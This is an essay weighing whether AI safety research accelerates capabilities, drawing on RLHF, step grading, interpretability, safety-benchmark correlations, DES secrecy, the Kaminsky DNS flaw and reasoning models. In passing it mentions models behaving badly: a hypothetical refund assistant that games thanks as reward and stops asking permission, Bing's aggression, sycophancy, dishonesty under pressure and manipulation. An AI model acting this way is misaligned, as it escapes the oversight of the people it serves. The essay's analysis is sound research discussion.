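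## When safety research itself makes systems more capable

A safety finding can speed up AI development without revealing any secret. A technique that makes a system do what its developers want usually also makes it more useful to customers, and other labs may adopt it for that reason alone. Researchers call work dual-use if it can both protect and harm, and the harm in this case is making systems more capable. People who favour withholding research expect this to happen often, while their opponents think the effect is tiny compared with that of existing capabilities work. Three pieces of safety research have been public long enough to check whether they had this effect.

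### Learning from human feedback

In June 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described a way to train a system on people's judgements instead of a score written by programmers, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. One reason was safety. A written score captures a goal only roughly, so a system may raise its score without doing what people wanted. The other reason was capability. Many tasks, such as scrambling an egg, have no obvious score, and the team wrote that overcoming this "would greatly expand the possible impact" of reinforcement learning.

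In the experiments, a person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It gave the clips total scores *R*₁ and *R*₂ and estimated the chance that the person would prefer the first as *e*^*R*₁ / (*e*^*R*₁ + *e*^*R*₂). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The system then trained to earn high scores from the reward model while people kept comparing new clips. They judged less than 1% of what the system did. After about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot could do a backflip, which had no obvious scoring formula. On some tasks, training with human feedback worked better than training with the true score.

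OpenAI's alignment team later applied the idea to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, March 2022) describes the result, called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked answers the model had produced, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model. People preferred the answers of a version with only 1.3 billion weights to those of the full GPT-3. Training the largest version this way took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. The team concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than building bigger models.

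InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3. On tasks where every fact had to come from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. That improvement is useful for both safety and sales. But InstructGPT's scores on some standard tests fell, which suggests that human feedback mostly helped the model use abilities it already had.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, on 30 November 2022. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

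### How much difference it made

That month, in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which he had helped start. He argued that researchers can't get far on the harder alignment problems until somebody has built the basic solution and seen where it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need many of the same parts as RLHF.

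Christiano thought the effect on capabilities had been small, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well and companies would have turned to human feedback anyway once it mattered commercially. He also argued that safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up. He "wildly" guessed that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer.

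Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka thought ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Habryka gave most of the credit to human feedback, while Christiano gave more to the free, simple chat window and to earlier progress that the public hadn't noticed.

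Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, which would make $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano readily accepted that. Christiano thought that releasing ChatGPT had brought very powerful AI one to four weeks closer, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so the share due to human feedback would be smaller.

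They had little evidence to settle the rest. OpenAI had trained one GPT-3 successor by imitation and the next with human feedback, and Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback, while another commenter blamed poor training data. The InstructGPT experiment doesn't settle the question either, because its best-known comparison was with a GPT-3 trained by neither method. The documents show that a safety team developed the technique and that OpenAI built products with it, but any estimate of how much sooner those products arrived is a guess.

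Another critic argued that if others would have developed human feedback anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference, and that if they wouldn't have, it had done harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, as it does in most of science. That is a good answer, but it applies to harms as well as benefits. His work gave safety researchers a head start on the problems of human feedback, but it also gave everyone better chatbots sooner.

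### Grading each step of the reasoning

In May 2023, OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which Sutskever co-wrote. The team trained one reward model to judge only the final answer to a maths problem. They trained another to judge every step of the working, using about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. The safety argument was that a system rewarded only for right answers may reach them by reasoning nobody would approve of, while grading the steps rewards reasoning that people can follow.

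The step grader was also better at choosing among many attempted solutions. Its choice was correct for 78% of a sample of problems from a standard maths test, against 72% for the answer grader. Developers often worry about an "alignment tax", the performance they give up to make a system safer. The team said this tax was negative, at least in mathematics.

The 2023 gain in maths is well documented, but the safety project's contribution to later reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, is an inference. OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, o1, in September 2024. It said only that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, without explaining how it graded the reasoning. The Chinese lab DeepSeek built its own reasoning model, R1, without relying on step-by-step grading. The recipe it published in January 2025 mainly rewarded correct final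 answers, and DeepSeek listed the technique among its unsuccessful attempts. Sutskever, describing current practice to Patel, also said that a grader scores the finished result.

Some safety researchers thought this sort of work had drifted from its purpose. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) complained that researchers increasingly used the term "scalable oversight" for step-by-step feedback and better mathematics. The term originally meant supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check.

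### Looking inside networks

The third case comes from interpretability. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict the word that came after it. If a story has already mentioned Mrs Dalloway, an induction head that reaches another "Mrs" will favour "Dalloway".

That December, a group of academics published H3, an alternative to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer compares each word with the others. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation attention needs, but only slightly more than doubles what H3 needs. Earlier designs of this type had been bad at recalling things from earlier in a text, so the group used the induction-head research to study how attention does it. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about the episode, quotes the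 H3 paper's acknowledgement of that research. It also quotes a passage from the paper on Hyena, a successor to H3, that thanks several interpretability researchers and says the work "would not have been possible" without such inspiration.

The influence is therefore documented, but its importance is unclear. Authors are generous in acknowledgements, and the group might have found the same design anyway. According to the post, H3 and Hyena probably wouldn't bring powerful AI much closer.

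A Stanford page, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, goes further and credits the study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models, including work on "attention sinks", words that attract a lot of attention whatever they mean. But the page counts informal analysis and trial and error as interpretability. Its examples show that understanding a network can help engineers improve it, but not quite that safety research has done so.

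Concern about H3 helped prompt a longer debate, according to a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*. In April 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether researchers should publish interpretability work. They saw three ways it could advance capabilities. It might directly produce a better system, though they knew of no case where it had. It might inspire one, as with H3 and Hyena. Or it might give engineers better tools for finding out why a model fails, and so help them improve it faster.

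Hobbhahn and Chan still favoured publishing most of it, because alignment is probably hard enough to need many people, and newcomers can't build on documents they never see. Past advances in capabilities had come mostly from broad insights and trial and error, not from understanding networks in detail. However, they warned that this reassuring record might only mean that interpretability was not yet good enough to be useful for anything. They expected the most useful tools for safety to be the most useful for capabilities too, so they recommended showing risky results to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They considered fundamental insights the riskiest to share, methods of detecting something inside a network safer, and another example of a known mechanism safer still.

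Soares, whose caution had shaped MIRI's policy, had made a similar prediction shortly before in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He wanted interpretability research to grow and thought it was not yet close to any insight that would greatly improve capabilities. But he expected that a field good enough to substantially help safety would "start stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us." He thought researchers would have to stop publishing before that happened, but could still share results within a network of people committed to not using them to advance capabilities.

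One reader replied that interpretability depends partly on good software tools, which improve only when thousands of people use them and complain. This reader would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if it meant every developer could easily look inside a model. Soares's plan makes more sense if the field advances through a few big insights that a small group can develop in private.

Soares agreed with Hobbhahn and Chan about most of the facts. They differed mainly over how to decide what to share. Hobbhahn and Chan would judge each result separately, while Soares expected the whole field to need closing. For a lab with an unpublished method, judging results separately seems better, because discovering why the refund assistant forgets will not make the lab's morning test of it more dangerous to share.

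### What safety benchmarks measure

The three cases are famous partly because they had large effects, so they may exaggerate how often safety work is dual-use. For *Safetywashing*, a broader study, Ren and Basart's team gave language models 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and combined each model's results into one capability score. This score explained about 71% of the variation in results among 26 chat models. The team then checked whether models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on safety benchmarks, the standard tests of safety.

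A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety. The team called any correlation below 40% low. For comparison, the average correlation between pairs of ability tests was 67.5%.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in oversight research | 88.8% |
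| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
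| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks largely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, which the team called "safetywashing". Sometimes the correlation with capability depended on the formula used. For example, calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because its formula also rewards correct answers. A measure that better isolates calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

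Scores on tests of what a model knows generally correlated with capability, but scores on tests of how it tends to behave did not. Later studies mostly support this. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, asked models factual questions neutrally, then pressured them to answer falsely. Models trained with more computing power tended to know more of the facts (a correlation of 87.3%) but to be less honest about them (−59.9%). *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models resort to dangerous actions, found almost no relationship between a model's safety and its general quality (a correlation of about 0.10, where 1 is perfect).

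Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that scores on several kinds of safety test were more closely related to capability than to scores on other tests of the same kind. More capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Scores on a popular test of social bias mostly reflected reasoning ability, because a model that reasons badly can give the same wrong answer as a prejudiced one.

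*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that such numbers can change a lot as more models are tested. It examines R-Judge, a test of whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. R-Judge's headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model correctly passed had a correlation of only 0.16 across 20 models, down from 0.85 across the first nine. The individual percentages in *Safetywashing*, which come from 26 chat models, are therefore best read as approximate.

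The bigger limitation for a lab deciding what to publish is that these studies show that capable models do well on certain safety tests, but not that working on those tests makes models more capable. *Safetywashing* also left out interpretability and the detection of hidden faults because they lacked established benchmarks. Its results are still useful as a warning sign. If a remedy raises a score that also rises with capability, the lab should check whether it has simply built a more capable model.

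### Which findings are most dual-use

Remedies are the most dual-use of the five kinds of safety finding. Human feedback and step-by-step grading were both remedies that immediately made systems more useful. A rival may also be able to copy what makes a system useful without copying what makes it safe. InstructGPT usually followed users' instructions even when that was harmful, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size. Some remedies, such as payment software that blocks large refunds, carry little of this risk.

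Explanations of a failure's cause come next. Most will never help anyone build a better system, but the induction-head research shows that some do, and other people may see how to use an explanation before the researchers who found it do. General theories are harder to rank. MIRI feared them most, but none of the three cases involved one, so there is little evidence either way.

Measurement tools are usually safe to share, except when they can also be used to train more capable systems. A reward model, for example, measures how much people like an answer, and OpenAI used one to train ChatGPT. Before publishing a test, a lab should therefore ask what a system would learn by training to pass it. An assistant trained on the lab's 400 morning requests would learn to ask a manager about refunds, which would add little to AI capabilities.

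Reports of observed failures are the least dual-use kind of safety research. They might show a capabilities team what to work on, but a team that sells a similar system would probably hear about the same failures from its customers.

### Why a new method may be worse

With a new method, one weakness may make a system both unreliable and not very useful, so that a single repair fixes both. The refund lab's training remedy may be such a repair, because it could preserve useful skills along with the habit of asking permission. Ouyang and colleagues used nearly the same technique in 2022, though their aim was to preserve skills rather than a restraint like asking permission. Training on human feedback had made their model worse at some reading and translation tests, so they mixed in training on the original text, which greatly reduced the decline.

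SSI could face a bigger version of this problem. If it has found a way for machines to generalise as well as people do, its systems might need only a few examples to learn a job or to learn what their owners forbid. The lab could hardly publish its result on learning prohibitions without helping others build systems that learn jobs from so few examples.

Christiano's reassurance is also less convincing here. He could say that safety researchers add little to capabilities because they are a few people in an enormous field where many others are already looking for the same improvements. In a company of about 50 people with a method nobody else has, the safety staff may be a large share of everyone working on it, and the first few repairs may be the most valuable. At least at first, the lab would get most of the extra capability. That matters for a company that promises to keep safety ahead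 of capabilities, because each repair could advance both.

A lab can test for this before deciding what to publish by running two copies of the refund assistant for a month, one with the original examples mixed into its updates and one without, then testing both on refunds and unrelated skills. If the remedy preserves only the habit of asking permission, it probably does little to improve capabilities, but if it also preserves the assistant's arithmetic and French, the lab has found part of a method for continual learning.

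## How much a safety finding reveals about the method

Even if the refund lab's remedy adds little to anyone's capabilities, publishing it could help a rival work out how the assistant learns. A paper has to describe some of the system to make sense, and readers infer the method mostly by ruling out those that don't fit the description.

How much a detail rules out depends on what the reader already suspected. Someone who thought the assistant's weights were fixed would learn a lot from hearing that it changes with use, but a rival who had heard Sutskever talk about continual learning would probably have assumed that already.

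### What each kind of finding has to describe

To report an observed failure, the lab has to say what the assistant was doing and when it went wrong. A report that "the assistant sometimes forgets to ask" would fit almost any system and help almost nobody. A report that "it always asks at release, but after three weeks it skips the question in one case out of five" would be much more useful. It would also suggest that the assistant keeps learning after release, because a system with fixed weights and no stored notes should treat the same request the same way on day 21 as on day one. A chart could reveal more than the text. If it showed the failure rate staying level during each day and jumping overnight, a reader could guess that the lab updates the weights once a night.

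The lab's measurement tool, the morning test, needs only 400 requests and the assistant's answers. It would work on any assistant, so it rules out very few of the learning methods the lab might be using. A test that looked inside the network would be riskier to publish, because the lab would have to say which parts to examine and what a healthy reading looked like, which would reveal some of the architecture.

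The cause of a failure is usually the most revealing finding, because explaining it means naming the part of the method that produces the failure. To explain why the assistant stopped asking, the lab has to mention the nightly update, which counts thanks as success.

How much a remedy reveals about the learning method depends on where it acts. If the remedy is payment software that blocks large refunds, readers can't rule out any method, because the software is outside the assistant. If the remedy is to mix original examples into each nightly update, readers learn that the assistant is updated, that the updates run on stored examples, and that old and new examples can go through the same process. They also learn that the remedy works, so they can rule out any method with which it would fail.

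A general theory reveals its assumptions. The lab's theorem covers any system that learns only from its users' approval, so it doesn't rule out any architecture. A sharper theorem would probably need narrower assumptions, and readers would suspect that the lab's own system met them. Broad descriptions are fairly safe to share because they fit many different projects. When Soares announced that MIRI would keep its technical details private, he still said that its new projects relied on high-level theoretical abstractions and that staff wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians.

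So the findings that reveal the most about a method differ somewhat from those that add the most to capability. A remedy can be useful without revealing much about the method, while an explanation that helps nobody build a better system may still describe the system the lab has built.

### A search through 64 directions

An invented example shows how quickly small clues add up. A rival knows that the lab has a new learning method. The rival lists 64 research directions that might lead to it, considers them equally likely, and tries them one at a time. The expected number of trials for *n* directions is (*n* + 1)/2, so the rival expects to need 32.5.

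Now the lab publishes a finding that fits only eight of the directions. Information theorists measure such a clue in bits, and each bit halves the number of possibilities. This finding cuts the list to an eighth of its length, which is three halvings, so it reveals 3 bits. The rival now expects to need 4.5 trials. If each trial takes a week, the lab has lost 28 weeks of expected lead time.

Suppose the lab is more careful and lets no paper reveal more than 2 bits. Its first paper reports that the assistant changes with use, which fits a quarter of the directions. A chart in the next paper shows that the changes happen overnight, which fits a quarter of those remaining. The last paper describes a remedy that requires old training examples, which fits a quarter of the rest.

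| Findings published | Directions left | Expected trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 32.5 |
| One | 16 | 8.5 |
| Two | 4 | 2.5 |
| Three | 1 | 1 |

A reviewer who looked at any one of these papers alone would see that it left 16 directions open and might reasonably approve it, but together the papers identify the method. Most of the rival's savings come from the first paper, which saves it 24 trials, while the last saves only 1.5. A lab that wants to protect its method therefore has to keep a running total of what it has revealed, including in interviews, because applying a strict rule to each paper separately is not enough.

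The arithmetic depends on several assumptions, and real research breaks most of them:

- The clues are independent. If all three papers fit the same 16 directions, the second and third reveal nothing new, and the rival still expects 8.5 trials.
- The rival reads the clues correctly. If there is a 20% chance that the 3-bit finding sends it to the wrong eight directions, it will sometimes waste eight trials and then have to search the other 56. The expected number rises from 4.5 to 10.9.
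- The directions are equally likely. If the rival already gives one direction a 50% chance and divides the rest evenly, it expects 17 trials without any clue. If its favourite is right, the lab's paper saves it nothing.
- The rival works on one direction at a time. A company with eight teams would need 4.5 rounds on average to find the method among 64 directions, and one round after the 3-bit finding. A company with 64 teams would save money but no time.
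- A trial settles the matter. In practice, a team may try the right direction, make a mistake and give up on it.
- The method is on the list. If nobody at the rival company has thought of it, ruling out the alternatives won't find it, although a strange enough finding might lead someone to think of it.

The example may overstate the danger for a real paradigm because of the last assumption. Most of the difficulty could lie in thinking of the idea at all, and the example skips that step by starting with a list that includes it. On the other hand, research directions are seldom as separate as items on a list, and a partly correct guess can lead to the right one.

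### How well AI agents use hints

The closest thing to a measurement comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set score at predicting unseen text as fast as possible. Contestants publish their code and usually describe their ideas, so others can build on them. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes.

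Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, used 19 of the earlier records to test AI agents. An agent received the code for one record and tried to match the speed of the next. It worked either without a hint or with some combination of three: pseudocode, which sets out the change as a series of programming steps; a description in ordinary language; and a short research paper about the change. If the old record took time *t*₁, the new record *t*₂ and the agent's version *t*ₐ, the agent's score was

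(*t*₁ − *t*ₐ) / (*t*₁ − *t*₂).

For example, an agent that got from ten minutes to nine when the human contestant had got to eight would score 50%.

Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. The table shows average scores with hints, as ranges across five ways of organising the agent's search for a solution.

| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
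| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% | 13–23% | 5–18% |
| Description | 16–26% | 6–10% | 9–19% | 3–14% |
| Short paper | 12–25% | 9–20% | 15–24% | 6–34% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% | 14–26% | 10–31% |

Even with all three hints about what to build, the best agent recovered less than half of the improvement. For o3-mini, the steps were much more useful than the prose, which is mildly reassuring for a lab that publishes a description and keeps its code private. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and broke the program. Zhao and colleagues also gave two of the models documentation for a programming tool that one of the records relied on, and both scored slightly lower with it.

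The same agents would probably have recovered less from a safety paper, because these hints described the improvement itself and a safety paper would describe it only in passing. The models may also have seen some of the records during training, which would inflate their scores. But the models date from early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect ran two newer agents on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Contestants may change only the optimiser (the update rule) and related settings. The agents could read other people's submissions, and one running Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. But when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

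Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* then tested 18 models without internet access. They started from code that needed 3,290 steps and knew only that a better method existed. The best human claim by then was 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6%, and GPT-5.5 closed only 8.1%, finishing at 3,234. In the earlier project, where GPT-5.5 could read other people's submissions, it had reached 2,950. It also had much more time and some help from staff in that project, so the submissions don't account for all of this large difference.

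Fable 5's result shows that a strong agent can get far knowing little more than that an answer exists. Sutskever expects the same of SSI's competitors. In his interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that when a company releases a new kind of system, it won't be clear how to build one, but "it will be clear that something different is possible, and that is information." He expects others would then try to work out how it was done.

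However, no run in the later test produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones. Nearly every model came up with the same good ideas. The stronger models did better because they tested borderline ideas several times and returned to old failures when circumstances changed, while weaker ones abandoned an idea after one unlucky run or a bug they had introduced themselves. For ideas like these, a rival's main problem is recognising that the right direction works, so a hint about the direction would help mainly by persuading the rival to persist. The speedrun can't show how agents would do with a paradigm whose ingredients nobody has published.

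Results also vary with the setup. In *NanoGPT-Bench* (2026), a similar test by Intology, coding agents recovered only 9.3% of human progress. They used most of their computing power to adjust settings and seldom tried to change the algorithm.

### The cipher whose designers kept their reasons secret

IBM faced the same problem with more at stake. In the early 1970s, a banking customer asked it to protect messages between cash machines and a central computer. This work led to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted as a national standard in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm, but IBM did not publish the reasons for its design. Coppersmith, one of the designers, later wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that publishing the reasons would have revealed a powerful way to break other ciphers.

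DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. In each round it combines parts of the message with parts of a secret key, then feeds the result, six bits at a time, into eight fixed tables that each return four bits. To combine two bits, DES uses an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An attacker who does not know the key *k* cannot predict *a* ⊕ *k*. But suppose the attacker has two messages, *a* and *b*, encrypted with the same key. Then

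(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

In differential cryptanalysis, the key cancels out, so the attacker knows how the inputs to a table differ without knowing either of them. If the table often turns one particular difference into another, the attacker can follow that pattern through the rounds and deduce the key.

IBM's team knew about the attack by 1974 and designed the tables to resist it. For any difference between two inputs there are 32 possible pairs, and one of the team's rules was that no more than eight of them could produce the same difference between outputs. Each table that a pattern passes through therefore cuts its probability to a quarter or less, and other rules forced patterns to pass through many tables. A cryptographer who read these rules would have wondered why IBM cared so much about differences between pairs, and would have been close to discovering the attack.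 After discussions with the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, IBM kept the rules private to preserve the country's advantage in cryptography.

IBM had in effect released a defense without explaining it, and the defense worked even for people who didn't know its purpose. Outside researchers began publishing differential cryptanalysis in 1990. Two of them, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, estimated that an attack on DES would still need about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted with the secret key, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

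In 1976, Martin Hellman and six colleagues discovered several of the rules by reverse engineering the published tables. Yet the attack did not appear in the open literature until many years later. It seems outsiders could see some of the rules without seeing why IBM had wanted them. In the example of the 64 directions, this is like having a clue worth several bits but no list of directions to narrow down.

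Secrecy also had drawbacks. Many people suspected that IBM was hiding a deliberate weakness, and Coppersmith wrote partly to show that the secret design rules had made DES stronger. He was defending his own work, but the difficulty of Biham and Shamir's attack supports his claim. The designers also missed a weakness to linear cryptanalysis, a newer attack by Mitsuru Matsui that exploits combinations of output bits that nearly match simple combinations of input bits. IBM's rules guarded against this for single output bits but, as far as Coppersmith could remember, not for combinations of them. He wrote that a stronger rule would have made DES more resistant. Outside cryptographers might have noticed the gap if IBM had published the rules.

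### The repair that narrowed the search

A more recent case went worse for the people keeping the secret. In early 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky was looking for a better way to stream video when he found a serious flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which converts website names into the numerical addresses computers use. MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) describes what followed.

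When a DNS server does not know an address, it asks another server. An attacker can try to reply first with a false address, but the reply must include the right identification number out of about 65,000. The server stores a genuine answer for a while and stops asking, so the attacker normally gets only a few guesses. Kaminsky realised that an attacker could make the server look up a series of names that don't exist, such as 1.google.com and 2.google.com. The server has no stored answers for these names, so each one gives the attacker another guess. One successful forgery can redirect everything the server sends to Google. Kaminsky's test attacks took as little as ten seconds.

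Kaminsky gathered experts and software makers at a secret meeting in March. Attackers often study a fix to find the flaw it corrects, so the group chose one that would hide the exact flaw. It made servers send each request from a randomly chosen port, a numbered channel on the computer. An attacker would also have to guess the port, which raised the number of attempts needed from tens of thousands to billions. The software makers released the fix together on 8 July, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw for 30 days.

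Researchers already had plenty of information to speculate from. In an alert that day, US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, named the general type of attack and the fix, and said that new techniques worked reliably against most DNS software. Thirteen days later, the German researcher Flake (2008) guessed in *DNS Speculation* that an attacker would request a string of invented names and forge the replies. He had done almost no work on such systems, and had spent a few minutes every other evening reading a beginner's guide.

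*Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?* (natron, 2008), a post to a security mailing list that evening, called Flake's guess "close, but incomplete". Flake, an outsider, had worked out most of the flaw from the repair and the announcement, but the missing details came from Matasano Security, a company that Kaminsky had briefed. Matasano published a full explanation the same day, possibly by accident, and withdrew it too late. Within days, a security project released working attack code, and attackers took over some of AT&T's servers to show people a fake Google page full of advertisements.

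The repair on its own would probably have revealed much less. Schneier pointed out in *The DNS Vulnerability* that the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein had used random ports in his own DNS program in 2000. Bernstein did not know about Kaminsky's attack but wanted to protect against attacks of that general type. Other software makers had eight years to look at his design, and it evidently did not lead them to the flaw. In July 2008 they all adopted the same repair on one day, and Kaminsky told the press that it was urgent, which made it obvious that there was a specific attack worth looking for. An AI lab would similarly reveal less by recommending a broad precaution early than by rushing it out after a failure.

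Hiding the flaw also made it harder to persuade administrators to install the repair. The repair did not work with some corporate firewalls, and many administrators complained that they could not weigh that disruption against a danger nobody would describe. Some researchers suspected Kaminsky of seeking publicity until he explained the flaw to them privately. When he described the flaw publicly on 6 August, 30 to 40 percent of the internet's name servers still lacked the repair. If the refund lab published its training remedy without saying what it was for, other developers might be just as slow to adopt it.

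Flake approved of nearly everything Kaminsky had done except his request that others not speculate publicly about the flaw. If an ordinary security researcher would need *N* days to work out the flaw, a bright criminal with money at stake might need *N*/4. As long as nobody guesses in public, nobody finds out what *N* is, and defenders may believe they have a month when they have a day. A lab that publishes a safety finding has much the same problem, since a rival that works out the method has no reason to announce it.

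### When the remedy is the method

IBM could withhold its explanation because the tables worked without it. SSI may not be able to separate its safety findings from its learning method in the same way. Sutskever told Patel that alignment may be difficult because a system's abilities to learn human values and to act on them are both fragile. "Are these not all instances of unreliable generalization?" he asked. He also thinks current models fall furthest short of people in generalisation, the ability to cope with new situations. He described SSI as an attempt to find out whether its ideas about understanding generalisation are correct.

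If he is right, a paper that explained how SSI had made its systems reliably follow human values would also explain how they learned everything else. Even if the paper left out every result about capabilities, it would identify the method, which in the invented search means providing all 6 bits.

Sutskever raised the idea as a question and said nobody yet knew what would happen if generalisation were much better. There is good reason to doubt that better generalisation would be enough, because a refund assistant that had it might learn more thoroughly that thanks count as success, and find cleverer ways to get them than skipping a question. It would help the assistant understand what its developers wanted, but they would still have to give it a reason to act on that. SSI could therefore have safety findings about what a system should learn from, such as a warning that thanks are a poor measure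 of good service, and could publish them without revealing how its systems generalise.

SSI could follow IBM's example only in part for failures that come from poor generalisation. Banks could use DES without understanding it because the protection was in the tables. If SSI's protection is in the way its systems learn, SSI could let people use those systems without explaining how they learn, but a rival that wanted to make its own system safer would need the method.

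## How long a new method stays secret

Withholding a safety paper keeps the method from a rival only until the rival finds it independently. Suppose a rival of the refund lab would need 12 months to find the method on its own and five months with the lab's paper. Publishing would then shorten the lab's lead by seven months. But it would also let outside safety researchers start work immediately instead of waiting for the rival's system to appear, which would give them up to 12 extra months.

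| | Lab withholds the paper | Lab publishes the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Rival has the method | Month 12 | Month 5 |
| Outsiders can start work | Month 12 | Month 0 |
| Outsiders' preparation before the rival has the method | None | 5 months |
| Outsiders' preparation by month 12 | None | 12 months |

Because the paper also speeds up the rival, outsiders get only five of those months before a second such system exists. Cutting the lead from 12 months to five could leave the developer too little time to build and test its controls. In Bostrom's example, a developer with a working system needed six more months to do this.

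A revealing paper shortens a lab's lead less when many rivals are already searching for the method. Suppose a rival has the same chance of finding it every month, and needs 12 months on average without the paper and five with it. If four such rivals worked independently, the first would succeed after three months on average without the paper and one and a quarter with it, so the lab would lose less than two months. SSI may not face that much competition, since Sutskever told Patel that the field now has more companies than ideas and that everyone had started doing the same thing. If he is right, few people are looking where SSI is looking, and a revealing paper would shorten its lead more.

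### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

The best recent evidence on how long a method stays secret comes from reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 without its training recipe. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to make better use of its chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. Two charts showed the model's scores rising steadily with more training and with more time to think. It also included several examples of the model's reasoning.

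Ordinary users saw only a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI said it had weighed "competitive advantage," users' experience, and its own wish to monitor the raw reasoning, for example to look for signs that the model was manipulating someone. Outside safety researchers would have liked to read the raw reasoning too.

Sixty-nine days later, DeepSeek (2024) released R1-Lite-Preview, which showed users its reasoning as it worked. DeepSeek said the model matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests and published its own chart of scores rising as the model reasoned for longer. On AIME, a difficult American exam for high-school students, R1-Lite-Preview scored 52.5% to o1-preview's 44.6%, according to *Reasoning Revealed*. It did worse than o1-preview on tests of graduate-level science, practical programming and logic.

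The full R1 followed in January 2025, about four months after o1-preview. It scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with the 74.4% OpenAI had reported in September 2024 for the full o1. DeepSeek released the weights, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method.

The core of the recipe is simple. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, and a program gives each a reward *r*, mainly for a correct final result. The training then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

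*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If four of the 16 answers are correct and each earns one point, the correct ones get an *A* of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. The update makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and the others less likely. Training this way raised the AIME score of R1-Zero, an early version that had no human examples of reasoning to imitate, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

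OpenAI's release had shown competitors that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought worked, and kept working as developers spent more on it. The published examples also showed what successful reasoning looked like, including a model identifying its mistakes and trying another approach.

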